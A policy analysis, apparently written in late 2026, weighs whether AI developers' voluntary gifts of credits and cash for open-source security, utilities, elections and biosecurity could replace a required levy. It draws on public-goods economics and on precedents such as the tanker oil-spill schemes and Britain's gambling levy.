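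In *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, Andreoni (1990) proposes instead that donors also get satisfaction from the act of giving, which he calls "warm glow". People may give out of sympathy or guilt, or because others expect them to. Because a government payment does not produce the same feeling, Andreoni concludes that it will only partly crowd out private gifts, and that subsidies for giving can work.

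Adding this motive to the example is straightforward. Suppose each developer also gains 2·ln(g) from its own gift, g:

- With no levy, each gives 6, for a total of 30.
- With a levy of 10, gifts fall to 24.1 and the total rises to 34.1, so the levy displaces 59% of its own value.
- With a levy of 1,000, the developers still give about 10.

A company can gain something from its own gift that it wouldn't gain from a rival's, such as a new customer. In the model, any private return of this kind has the same effect as the warm glow a person feels from giving. It raises the total given and makes the company less likely to stop giving when a government pays too.

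Donors may also care about different kinds of defence. Chung (2024), in *Differentiated Public Goods*, shows that such differences can explain why many people give and why public money does not displace their gifts dollar for dollar. A company that gives because it depends on Python has little reason to stop when a levy funds security staff at water utilities.

### How much crowding out researchers have found

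*Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) reviews the main estimates. An early paper by Abigail Payne found that private gifts fell by about half the value of government grants. *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, by Andreoni and Payne, used data on more than 8,000 American charities and found that gifts fell by 72% of the grants' value. Their study of more than 13,000 Canadian charities found a fall of almost 100%.

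Much of this fall happened because the charities did less fundraising. A typical charity sets a fundraising target for the year and makes less effort once it reaches it, so a grant leaves it with less to raise. This explains about 70% of the crowding out in the American study and 64% in the Canadian one. Canadians who gave directly, without attending events such as gala dinners, gave more after a government grant, possibly because they took the grant as evidence that the charity was good.

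British lottery grants had a similar effect. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith used data on over 5,000 applications to compare charities that won grants with charities that had similar scores but didn't. The grants seemed to attract other income, especially for charities with incomes below £1 million a year. The PHP Foundation is below that size. A large grant can also help with projects that no single donor can afford, because it makes other donors more confident that the project will go ahead.

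About two-thirds of estimates in the wider literature show lower donations where government support is higher, according to the meta-analysis *Government support and charitable donations*. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* finds little evidence that public spending displaces gifts of money or time. Simple comparisons can understate crowding out, because a disaster makes governments and donors give more at the same time. The lottery study is less prone to this problem because it compares charities that applied to the same programme.

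Most of these donors were people rather than technology companies, so the percentages may not carry over. The fundraising effect might still apply, because open-source foundations also have to ask companies for money. But the rates are of little use for predicting the effect of a very large levy. A 72% rate applied to a $240 million levy would mean companies cutting their gifts by $173 million, more than ten times the cash they gave in 2026.

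The expectation of public money can also reduce voluntary giving, even before any of that money arrives. Hall's *Crowding Out in Public Goods with a Provision Point Technology* reports an experiment in which the government would pay, through a compulsory tax, if voluntary giving failed. Participants gave less than in sessions without this backup. If developers expect programmes like Gold Eagle to grow into a publicly funded repair service, they may wait for it instead of giving.

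### Finding flaws and installing fixes

So far the example has treated every dollar of defence as interchangeable. Varian, drawing on earlier work by Jack Hirshleifer, distinguishes three ways in which people's efforts can combine:

- Total effort: the result depends on the sum, as when builders all add to one city wall.
- Best effort: only the greatest effort matters, as when a city has several walls and the highest one protects it.
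- Weakest effort: only the smallest effort matters, as when attackers can enter at the lowest point of the wall.

Finding one flaw is close to a best-effort task. After Calif demonstrated a working attack on PHP, a second report of the same problem added much less. Hirshleifer's analysis implies that it is usually efficient for only those with the lowest costs to do such work. AI developers are well suited to it because they can run their own models cheaply. But finding flaws across thousands of programs is closer to total effort, since scanning curl doesn't reveal flaws in PHP.

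Installing fixes is often a weakest-effort task, and a better scanner doesn't protect a computer that nobody updates. Suppose an office network has 50 computers, any of which would let an attacker into the rest, and each has a 95% chance of having the latest fix. The chance that all 50 have it is only 8%. Raising each computer's chance to 99% increases the chance for all 50 to 61%.

Varian shows that when everyone's safety depends on the lowest effort, the participant with the lowest benefit relative to cost sets the level for everybody. Say a hospital and a small clinic share a system for patient records, and the safety of both depends on x, the lower of their two efforts. The hospital gains 10·ln(x) dollars, the clinic gains 2·ln(x), and each pays $1 per unit of its own effort. The hospital would choose 10 units if only its own effort mattered, but the clinic would stop at 2, so the hospital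 has no reason to do more than 2 either.

If a donor paid half of the clinic's costs, the clinic would choose 4, and the hospital would follow. The hospital could even pay this subsidy itself and still be better off. Giving the hospital free access to a better model would change nothing as long as the clinic stayed at 2. Help with installation should therefore go to whoever is furthest behind.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people relied on others least when the weakest effort decided the outcome and most when the best effort did, as theory predicts. In a small group where the weakest effort counts, anyone who slacks makes the outcome worse for everyone, including themselves.

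The record for software is almost the reverse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all pay to find vulnerabilities, so much so that maintainers receive duplicate reports, while many software owners never install the fixes. One reason is that the owners are a large group who don't watch one another. Varian finds that when a system's reliability depends on whoever makes the least effort, and participants' costs differ, adding participants makes the system less reliable because the group is more likely to include someone with very high costs. The many outdated PHP installations fit this finding well.

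Another reason is that installing a patch often protects mainly the system's owner, so it's only partly a public good. A flower shop that leaves its website unpatched does not usually endanger the shop next door. Developers also have commercial reasons to pay for discovery, which the theory of best-effort goods leaves out.

The amount of defence needed also depends on how attackers respond. In Varian's model of one defender and one attacker, the outcome depends on each side's cost of effort divided by what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up, and the defender needs to do only enough to deter them. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to work at full capacity. If the defender's ratio is 0.2 and AI cuts the attacker's from 0.3 to 0.1, the need for defence jumps once the attacker's ratio falls below 0.2, and donors who base next year's gifts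 on this year's attacks would be unprepared.

### Gifts that sell the donor's own service

A developer will give more if giving also brings in profit. Suppose $1 of credits costs 40 cents to serve, brings in 10 cents of profit from later sales, and adds 50 cents' worth of defence. The developer's net cost is then 30 cents, or 60 cents per dollar's worth of defence. In the original example, it would stop giving when 20/G = 0.6, at a total of 33 instead of 20. If later profits rose to 40 cents, the credits would cost it nothing, and it would give as many as recipients could use.

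A company with this motive would probably give its own service rather than cash, for a limited time, to organisations that can pay for it afterwards. Most of the record fits this prediction. Credits far exceed cash in 2026, OpenAI aims for defenders to use its $1 billion within six months, and Project Glasswing's participants pay Anthropic's prices once their credits run out.

However, a developer that wanted to help cheaply would also prefer credits, since they usually cost it less than their face value. The choice of recipients helps to distinguish this motive from seeking sales. A company seeking sales should choose large organisations with budgets, while one limiting the cost of helping should choose people who would never have paid, because it then loses no sales. Glasswing's launch partners, ten of which were large companies, fit the sales motive, although they also run software that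 billions of people use. OpenAI's priority for small utilities, nonprofits and volunteer maintainers fits it less well.

Gifts meant to win customers are fairly resistant to being crowded out by a levy, because the levy does not remove the prospect of new sales. It might even strengthen the sales motive if it gave utilities money to spend on AI models. But the gifts would shrink if a developer ran short of computing capacity and had to turn away paying customers.

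### Gifts that protect the donor's own systems

A developer that builds on open-source software gains directly when somebody repairs it. The simple model already includes this benefit, which the developer shares with others. The developer gets an extra private return by influencing which repairs happen first, for example by paying for work on a library that its own servers use.

A company with this motive would give cash and staff time as well as credits, because it needs the repair to work and so has to provide whatever is missing. It would support software it uses, and keep doing so for years, but would rarely help town halls or election offices.

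The cash gifts fit this pattern better than the credits. All the cash that frontier developers have confirmed or promised for 2026 is for open-source software, and none is confirmed for utilities, elections or biosecurity. Google and Microsoft were funding Alpha-Omega by 2022, before the recent surge in AI-generated reports. Anthropic's gift to the Python Software Foundation also fits, since AI developers use Python heavily.

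PHP is a less clear case. None of the frontier developers is among the PHP Foundation's 15 largest sponsors. This may be because they depend on the language less than website hosts do, or because they depend on it but let others pay. A developer could distinguish these explanations by publishing a list of the open-source packages it uses, weighted by importance, with its payments to each one.

### Gifts that please customers

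Some customers will pay more, or stay longer, if a company does something they approve of. The economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak analyse companies that sell an ordinary product together with a contribution to a public good. In their model, competing companies provide only as much of the public good as ordinary voluntary giving would. Customers are tempted to let others pay the higher price, so the free-rider problem moves from the companies to their customers.

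Giving to impress customers works only if they can see the gift. Companies with this motive will probably announce large round numbers and choose sympathetic recipients and causes already in the news. They have little reason to pay for years of unglamorous maintenance. The 2024 election fund fits this description, as does the habit of announcing credits at face value, since a customer who reads "$100 million" cannot tell how much the credits cost the donor.

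The desire for public credit explains other gifts poorly. If Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had wanted public credit for the March joint gift, they could have published what each paid. They may have cared more about the opinion of the foundations and programmers, who would know.

The motive should be stronger for a company whose customers care about the cause. Sentry sells tools to programmers, many of whom use or write open-source software, and it pays far more per developer than the Open Source Pledge's minimum. This is one example, and Sentry may pay more because its founders care about open source. But it suggests that AI developers could give more under pressure from programmers than under pressure from the general public.

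### Gifts that forestall a law

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett studied companies that clean up voluntarily to discourage stricter environmental rules. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so if companies do enough by themselves, people who want a law may decide it's no longer worth the effort. A credible threat of regulation could therefore improve companies' behaviour even if no law passes. The researchers found that American releases of toxic chemicals fell more where the threat of regulation was greater.

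A rough limit on such a gift is the law's cost to the developer multiplied by how much the gift reduces the law's chance of passing. If a levy would cost a developer $200 million, as in the row of the first table where developers pay for everything, a gift that makes the levy five percentage points less likely is worth up to $10 million to that developer. Companies will give less than they think the law would cost them, since otherwise they would prefer the law.

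Avoiding a law benefits every developer, including those that gave nothing. Companies that give to avoid a law will therefore probably act jointly, so that rivals can't benefit without contributing. They will probably make promises when lawmakers are paying attention, direct the money to groups that lawmakers care about, and scale back their promises as the threat of a law fades.

The Munich accord of 2024 fits this well. Companies signed it early in a major election year, its promises expired when that year ended, and the ledger lists no joint election fund for the American midterms of 2026. OpenAI's offer to water utilities and local governments also reaches organisations in every legislator's district. But companies that sincerely wanted to protect elections would also have acted in an election year, and utilities do need help. A better test would compare gifts in places where a levy was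 close to becoming law with gifts in similar places where it was not.

The threat of a levy may lead companies to give more in the hope of preventing it, but this reason for giving disappears once the levy becomes law. Gifts meant to prevent a levy should therefore fall by more at that point than gifts meant to win customers.

### What these motives predict for 2027

Credits will probably continue on a large scale if developers have spare computing capacity. For governments, discounts are likely to replace them, because OpenAI's half-price offer runs until the end of 2028, long after its target date for using the $1 billion. Cash will probably stay in the tens of millions of dollars or below and go mainly to open-source foundations. It could drop sharply, since the companies have promised very little for 2027.

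Elections and biosecurity will probably get little from the companies unless a scandal or a proposed law draws attention to them. The OpenAI Foundation could be an exception, because it doesn't need a commercial return.

The prediction about cash is the most likely to be wrong, because giving also depends on the views of a few executives, who may care about defence for its own sake. None of the four commercial motives would easily explain a developer's promise to pay the wages of security staff at small water utilities for several years. Such a gift would bring few sales, do little for the developer's own systems and continue after the publicity had faded. Several gifts like that would be good evidence that companies will give much more than predicted.

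## Testing whether voluntary giving could replace required payments

Voluntary giving could replace a levy only if it did what a well-designed levy would do. The table lists six tests and how developers' gifts have done on each.

| Test | What gifts would have to achieve | Record up to 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough money | Cover the need that users can't reasonably pay for | About half of the open-source work that AI has added, in the middle case |
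| Continuity | Let defenders hire people for several years | $0.75 million in cash clearly promised for 2027 |
| Allocation by need | Go where they prevent the most harm | All confirmed or promised cash for 2026 is for open source |
| Coverage | Make up for companies that don't give | Meta was not among the March donors, and PHP's 15 largest sponsors include no frontier developer |
| Cash where cash is needed | Pay wages | Cash is less than 2% of giving in 2026 at face value |
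| Public accounts | Show what donors paid and what it achieved | No published total for the credits that defenders have used |

### The best answers on each test

Supporters of voluntary giving can point out that the need is very uncertain. If the lowest estimate is right, the cash promised for 2026 already covers the open-source work that AI has added. Supporters of a levy can reply that even the highest estimate, $240 million a year, is only 0.4% of the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that small utilities have no confirmed cash.

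The best evidence that voluntary funding can last is that Google and Microsoft have funded Alpha-Omega since 2022. Public money can also stop suddenly, as American states found when they lost federal cybersecurity support. A levy reserved by law for defence is harder to cut than an ordinary budget, but a legislature can still repeal it.

Donors choose the broad purpose of their money, but not always who receives it. Alpha-Omega chooses the recipients of its grants, but it can't move donors' money from Linux to a hospital. OpenAI gives priority to small utilities and local governments. Politicians might not allocate the money much better if they favoured their own districts.

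If a few donors give enough, it matters less whether every developer contributes, because the money is equally useful to a maintainer whichever company gives it. The record shows no sign that a few donors will give enough. A national levy would also miss some developers, since a foreign company that releases an open-weight model for free may earn nothing in the country that imposes the levy.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is the best case for giving credits instead of cash. The government is providing £100 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI is providing £100 million in computing, credits and model access, and Anthropic is providing up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The lab will work on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments. This work can use a lot of computing, and public money can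 pay the lab's scientists.

The companies' share is worth up to $268 million at the exchange rate in Reid (2026), *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, although that article misprints pounds as euros. The ledger lists it as a biosecurity gift at face value, with no cash and an unknown period. It is by far the largest biosecurity gift to date, but it would be much less useful without the government's £100 million.

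Publishing accounts is the easiest test for developers to pass, because they already have the figures. Government accounts would normally show a levy's total, but they may not show whether anyone installed a fix.

### Two voluntary schemes that gave way to law

After the Torrey Canyon oil spill of 1967, tanker owners set up an agreement called TOVALOP, in which they promised to clean up spills from their own ships or compensate governments that did. Claimants did not have to prove that the owner was at fault, according to ITOPF, the owners' federation that ran the scheme. A second agreement, CRISTAL, added compensation paid by cargo owners.

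TOVALOP covered half of the world's tanker tonnage when it took full effect in October 1969, and 80% six months later. By 1977 its members had 98% of the "Free World" fleet, according to *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977), while only 32 countries had ratified the treaty on the same subject. This is the strongest precedent for relying on companies, because nearly all of them joined, and they did so faster than most governments ratified the treaty.

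But the industry had always meant the agreements to be temporary. They became less important as more countries ratified the treaties, and in May 1996 a new convention brought in considerably higher compensation limits, according to The Swedish Club's *Rule 33 Membership of ITOPF*. Gard's *TOVALOP / ITOPF / CRISTAL* (1996) reports that TOVALOP's members voted that November to end it. Both schemes stopped on 20 February 1997. Owners thought the schemes were no longer needed or cost-effective, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching the World Hole appears in tanker spill cover* (1997), though an insurer warned that nobody knew what would happen after the next few spills. The law therefore replaced a scheme that had worked for 27 years. Because the schemes paid spill by spill, they have no yearly total to compare with AI companies' gifts.

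British gambling companies made a much weaker promise. Their licence rules let each company decide how much to contribute to research, education and treatment, according to the Gambling Commission. IBTimes UK's *Changes to UK Gambling Regulations Coming into Effect This April* reports that members of the main trade body gave over £170 million in four years, or about £42.5 million a year.

A compulsory levy replaced these donations in April 2025 because the government wanted sustainable funding and a charge on every licensed operator. It has raised just under £120 million in a year, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*. That is 2.8 times what the trade body's members had been giving, though the true increase is smaller if other companies also gave. Operators pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, and online companies pay the top rate, according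 to Wiggin's *Gambling White Paper*. An operator that doesn't pay loses its licence (law firm Harris Hagan's *White Paper Series*).

The change also did some damage. The charity GambleAware had long campaigned for a levy and expected to go on distributing the money. The government gave that job to public bodies instead, and GambleAware closed in March 2026. In the same month the software company Gamban shut down TalkBankStop, a free service that helped people block gambling sites. According to SBC News (2026), Gamban said the new public funder would not support it because it was a limited company. An AI levy with the same rule would exclude Calif and Trail of Bits, the security firms that worked with OpenAI on open-source flaws.

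### Two that stayed voluntary

In April 2014, researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read secrets from a server's memory. That month, a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, each promised $100,000 a year for three years to the new Core Infrastructure Initiative. The initiative had already secured at least $3.9 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Heartbleed, tech giants team up to fund open-source projects* (2014). Five weeks later, the Linux Foundation (2014) named OpenSSL and two other widely used projects as the first to get support.

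No levy could have moved that quickly. But by 2015, according to Silicon UK's *Linux Foundation’s CII Continues To Fund Open-Source Security Efforts* (2015), the commitments had reached only about $5.5 million over three years, or $1.8 million a year. eWeek reports that each donor also got a seat on the committee that steered the fund. By 2021 the Linux Foundation was raising money again, for OpenSSF, and the companies that backed OpenSSF's 2022 plan pledged only about a fifth of its cost. The initiative may well have made OpenSSL safer, but it did not give open source a steady income.

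The drug industry's AMR Action Fund invests in treatments for bacteria that have become resistant to existing antibiotics. Doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve, so the drugs earn too little to attract much investment. More than 20 companies backed the fund in July 2020, and it expected to raise over $1 billion. It buys shares in small companies that are testing new drugs, according to AMR Action Fund's *How We Invest*. The fund was still active in 2026.

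The fund's survival is weak evidence that gifts can replace public money, because the industry never claimed that they could. The companies launched it while asking governments to change how they pay for antibiotics, according to Scrip's *Big Pharma’s $1Bn Antibiotic Development Fund Offers ‘Breathing Room’ For Reimbursement Fix* (2020). The industry's trade body says the fund "cannot address the fundamental problem" of too few new antibiotics (IFPMA's *AMR Action Fund*). In March 2026, the Access to Medicine Foundation's review of 25 drug companies found that resistance was growing faster than the industry's efforts against it (*Tools to fight AMR exist, but industry-wide action is needed*, 2026).

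| Scheme | How it resembles AI companies' giving | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| TOVALOP and CRISTAL | An industry paid for harm to outsiders | A leaking tanker has a known owner, while the model behind a cyberattack is often unknown |
| Gambling donations | Companies chose how much to give towards harm from their own products | Britain licenses gambling operators and can shut out those that don't pay |
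| Core Infrastructure Initiative | Some of the same donors, the same foundation and some of the same software | The donors were not also sending maintainers thousands of AI-generated reports |
| AMR Action Fund | Companies paid for work that the market neglects | The fund gets shares in return, so the ledger would count it as an investment |

### The case for relying on gifts

Speed is the best argument for voluntary giving. The British government began consulting on its gambling levy in October 2023, and operators' first payments were due in October 2025. If consultation on an AI levy began today and the process took as long, the levy would raise its first money in late 2028. That is a long delay when open-weight models are only four to six months behind the leading ones. By contrast, OpenAI launched Patch the Planet in June 2026, and within two months one of its partners had shown that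 the PHP flaw was dangerous.

Developers can also provide things that tax money can't buy, such as early access to an unreleased model and help from people who know it well. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre worked with OpenAI to contain the damage from the PHP flaws, according to Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*. Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international affairs, told Bloomberg that the biosecurity lab would combine frontier AI with Britain's scientific strength and the government's expertise.

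These are good reasons to keep the gifts but weaker reasons to oppose a levy, since a company can pay a levy and still share its models. Clifford was praising a partnership, not arguing against required payments. President Trump's objection is broader, as MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that he has repeatedly rejected new AI rules on the grounds that they could slow American technology. A charge of 0.4% of revenue probably wouldn't slow it much, though a badly designed levy might.

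Defenders also need more than expertise in AI. Phil Estes, an engineer at AWS, told Higgins for *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* that getting a fix into an existing project is the tricky step, because open source depends on trust. Neither a stranger from OpenAI nor a government official would have that trust at first, but either could pay people who already do.

### The case for requiring payment

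*Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to* (Seldo, 2026) argues that 30 years of voluntary schemes have failed to pay maintainers because asking companies one by one doesn't scale. Seldo proposes that package registries charge companies and automatically pass part of the money to maintainers. This would deal with free riders without a new tax. However, it would charge businesses for using open source, not AI developers for the extra work their models cause, and it wouldn't help a water utility.

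Others want companies to pay more but don't propose a levy. Quintin, writing for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, says corporations should contribute money and people to open source. The Indian Express' *Who keeps the internet running* reports that Ondřej Surý, the volunteer who packages PHP, believes businesses that profit from open source must help fund its upkeep.

In a letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups said that AI companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding safety standards and independent audits. The letter doesn't discuss funding, but the same reasoning applies to voluntary funding, because a company can stop giving whenever it likes.

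Predictability may be worth as much as the extra money. Suppose a foundation can choose between a certain $600,000 a year and an even chance each year of $1.4 million or nothing. The second option averages $700,000 a year, but the first is better for hiring, because under the second the foundation could not safely offer two engineers permanent jobs until it had built up savings.

Governments can raise predictable money from general taxes instead of charging developers. In its October Budget, Britain announced £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for cyber threats to critical infrastructure, and £120 million more for the AI Security Institute. Taxpayers then bear the cost, rather than the companies whose models add to it. That may be acceptable if the priority is to pay defenders soon.

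### Whether any government requires such payments

As of 4 December 2026, no government is known to have enacted a required payment by AI developers for outside defence, or to have formally proposed one. A less publicised bill may exist, for example in an American state legislature. The best-known proposals would make AI companies pay for something else:

| Proposal | What companies would pay | Purpose | Status |
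|---|---|---|---|
| Bill by US Senator Bernie Sanders | Half of the biggest AI companies' stock, once | Sovereign wealth fund | Introduced June 2026 |
| Bill by US Senator Mark Kelly | Contributions from companies that benefit most from AI | Trust fund for workers and communities | Introduced September 2026 |
| Australian Academy of Science | 2.5% of the revenue of AI providers and data-centre operators | National computing and AI research | Submitted to a parliamentary committee |
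| British think tank | Tax on AI tokens | General revenue | Idea only |
| British Treasury | Taxes on owning or using AI systems, among other options | Replacing lost taxes on wages | Early study, no decision |

The details come from PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), Australian Academy of Science's *Data centres alone won’t make Australia an AI nation*, McElroy's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026) and Okaz's *هل تدفع الروبوتات الضرائب؟*, which relays a report in the Daily Telegraph. The Australian plan is closest in design to a defence levy. It copies the country's levies on farmers, which fund research that benefits a whole rural industry. A government could adapt this design to defence by changing what the money is spent on.

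Most other American bills regulate the developers' own models. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists proposals for audits, ways to shut models down and a ban on superintelligence. New York's RAISE Act sets up an office to oversee large frontier developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Even if developers had to pay for that office, their money would fund their own supervision rather than cyber or societal defence.

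A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy comes closer to the tanker schemes. Developers would be liable for hacking by AI agents if they knew, or had reason to know, what the agents could do and failed to take reasonable precautions. This could make models safer, and victims might recover some of their losses. But the bill would not pay maintainers who repair flaws before anyone exploits them.

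*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the British government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems. OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the biosecurity lab became public about a week later. This timing fits the theory that companies give more when a law seems near, but the lab probably took months to negotiate. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as saying that the government's announcement of its wider plans contained "no obligation on AI developers".

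### Mixed arrangements and how companies could game them

Governments can match companies' gifts with public money instead of relying only on gifts or only on a levy. Matched funding keeps the developers' help and supplies the missing cash. The biosecurity lab's funding looks similar, although the government hasn't said that its £100 million depended on the companies' gifts.

The most obvious way for companies to exploit matched funding is to give something with a high price that costs them little to provide. Suppose the £200 million for the lab consists entirely of credits, split evenly between OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab uses 60% of them, and would have bought a quarter of that use anyway. If serving costs are 60 pence per pound of use for OpenAI and 15 pence for Anthropic, the gifts would cost the companies about £42 million and £22 million, including lost sales. If governments matched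 gifts at face value, Anthropic could trigger £100 million of public funding at a cost of £22 million. Companies could also ask for a match on gifts they had already planned. A government could prevent most of this by matching only new cash, or by valuing credits at cost after recipients have used them, but the companies would still influence where public money goes.

A binding multi-year pledge would do the most to keep funding continuous. If a developer contracted to pay the PHP Foundation $600,000 a year for five years, the foundation could hire two engineers and sue if the payments stopped.

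The wording of the contract matters a lot. Under CRISTAL's *Contract Regarding A Supplement To Tanker Liability For Oil Pollution*, each oil company owed its duties only to CRISTAL and the other members, so a fishing village hit by a spill had no obvious right to enforce them. The contract also ran for only three years, and the boards let it lapse in 1997. An AI developer could weaken a pledge in the same ways. It could also promise a share of operating profit, which would have let Anthropic pay nothing for the first nine months of 2026. A fixed sum owed directly to the recipient would avoid these problems, but a contract still can't bind a company that refuses to sign.

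A law could also require a payment but let companies meet part of it with approved gifts. This would cover every developer subject to the law and still reward those that provide access and staff. If Anthropic owed $100 million and could pay half in gifts, giving $50 million in credits would cost it about $11 million under the same assumptions as before, reducing its total cost to $61 million. It could also choose gifts that protect its own software or train future customers.

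The old British gambling rule set no minimum, so an operator could comply with a token donation. A better rule would count gifts at their audited cost, limit them to recipients that a public body had approved, and require enough cash to cover wages. Checking this would take time, and small defenders might find the approval process harder than applying for a grant.

The last option is a legal duty to pay that applies only if gifts fall short. Suppose five developers must together give $50 million in cash each year, and a levy collects any shortfall from them in equal shares. A company that gives nothing might then pay nothing if the others reach the target, and if they don't, it splits the shortfall with companies that did give. In Hall's experiment, people gave less when a compulsory tax backed up their gifts, which suggests that many would wait. It would be better to give each company its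 own target of $10 million and charge it $1.50 for every dollar it falls short.

Companies could still relabel existing salaries as gifts or delay payment. If auditors finished the 2027 accounts in the summer of 2028 and the bill arrived that autumn, a company could keep the money for most of another year. Interest on late payments would remove much of that advantage.

The size of the target would be the hardest part to protect from lobbying, because estimates of the need vary so much. For open source, a target at the lowest estimate would change nothing, while one at the highest would require almost 19 times the cash promised for 2026. Developers would have a strong reason to argue for the lowest estimate, and they have most of the data on how many flaws their models find.
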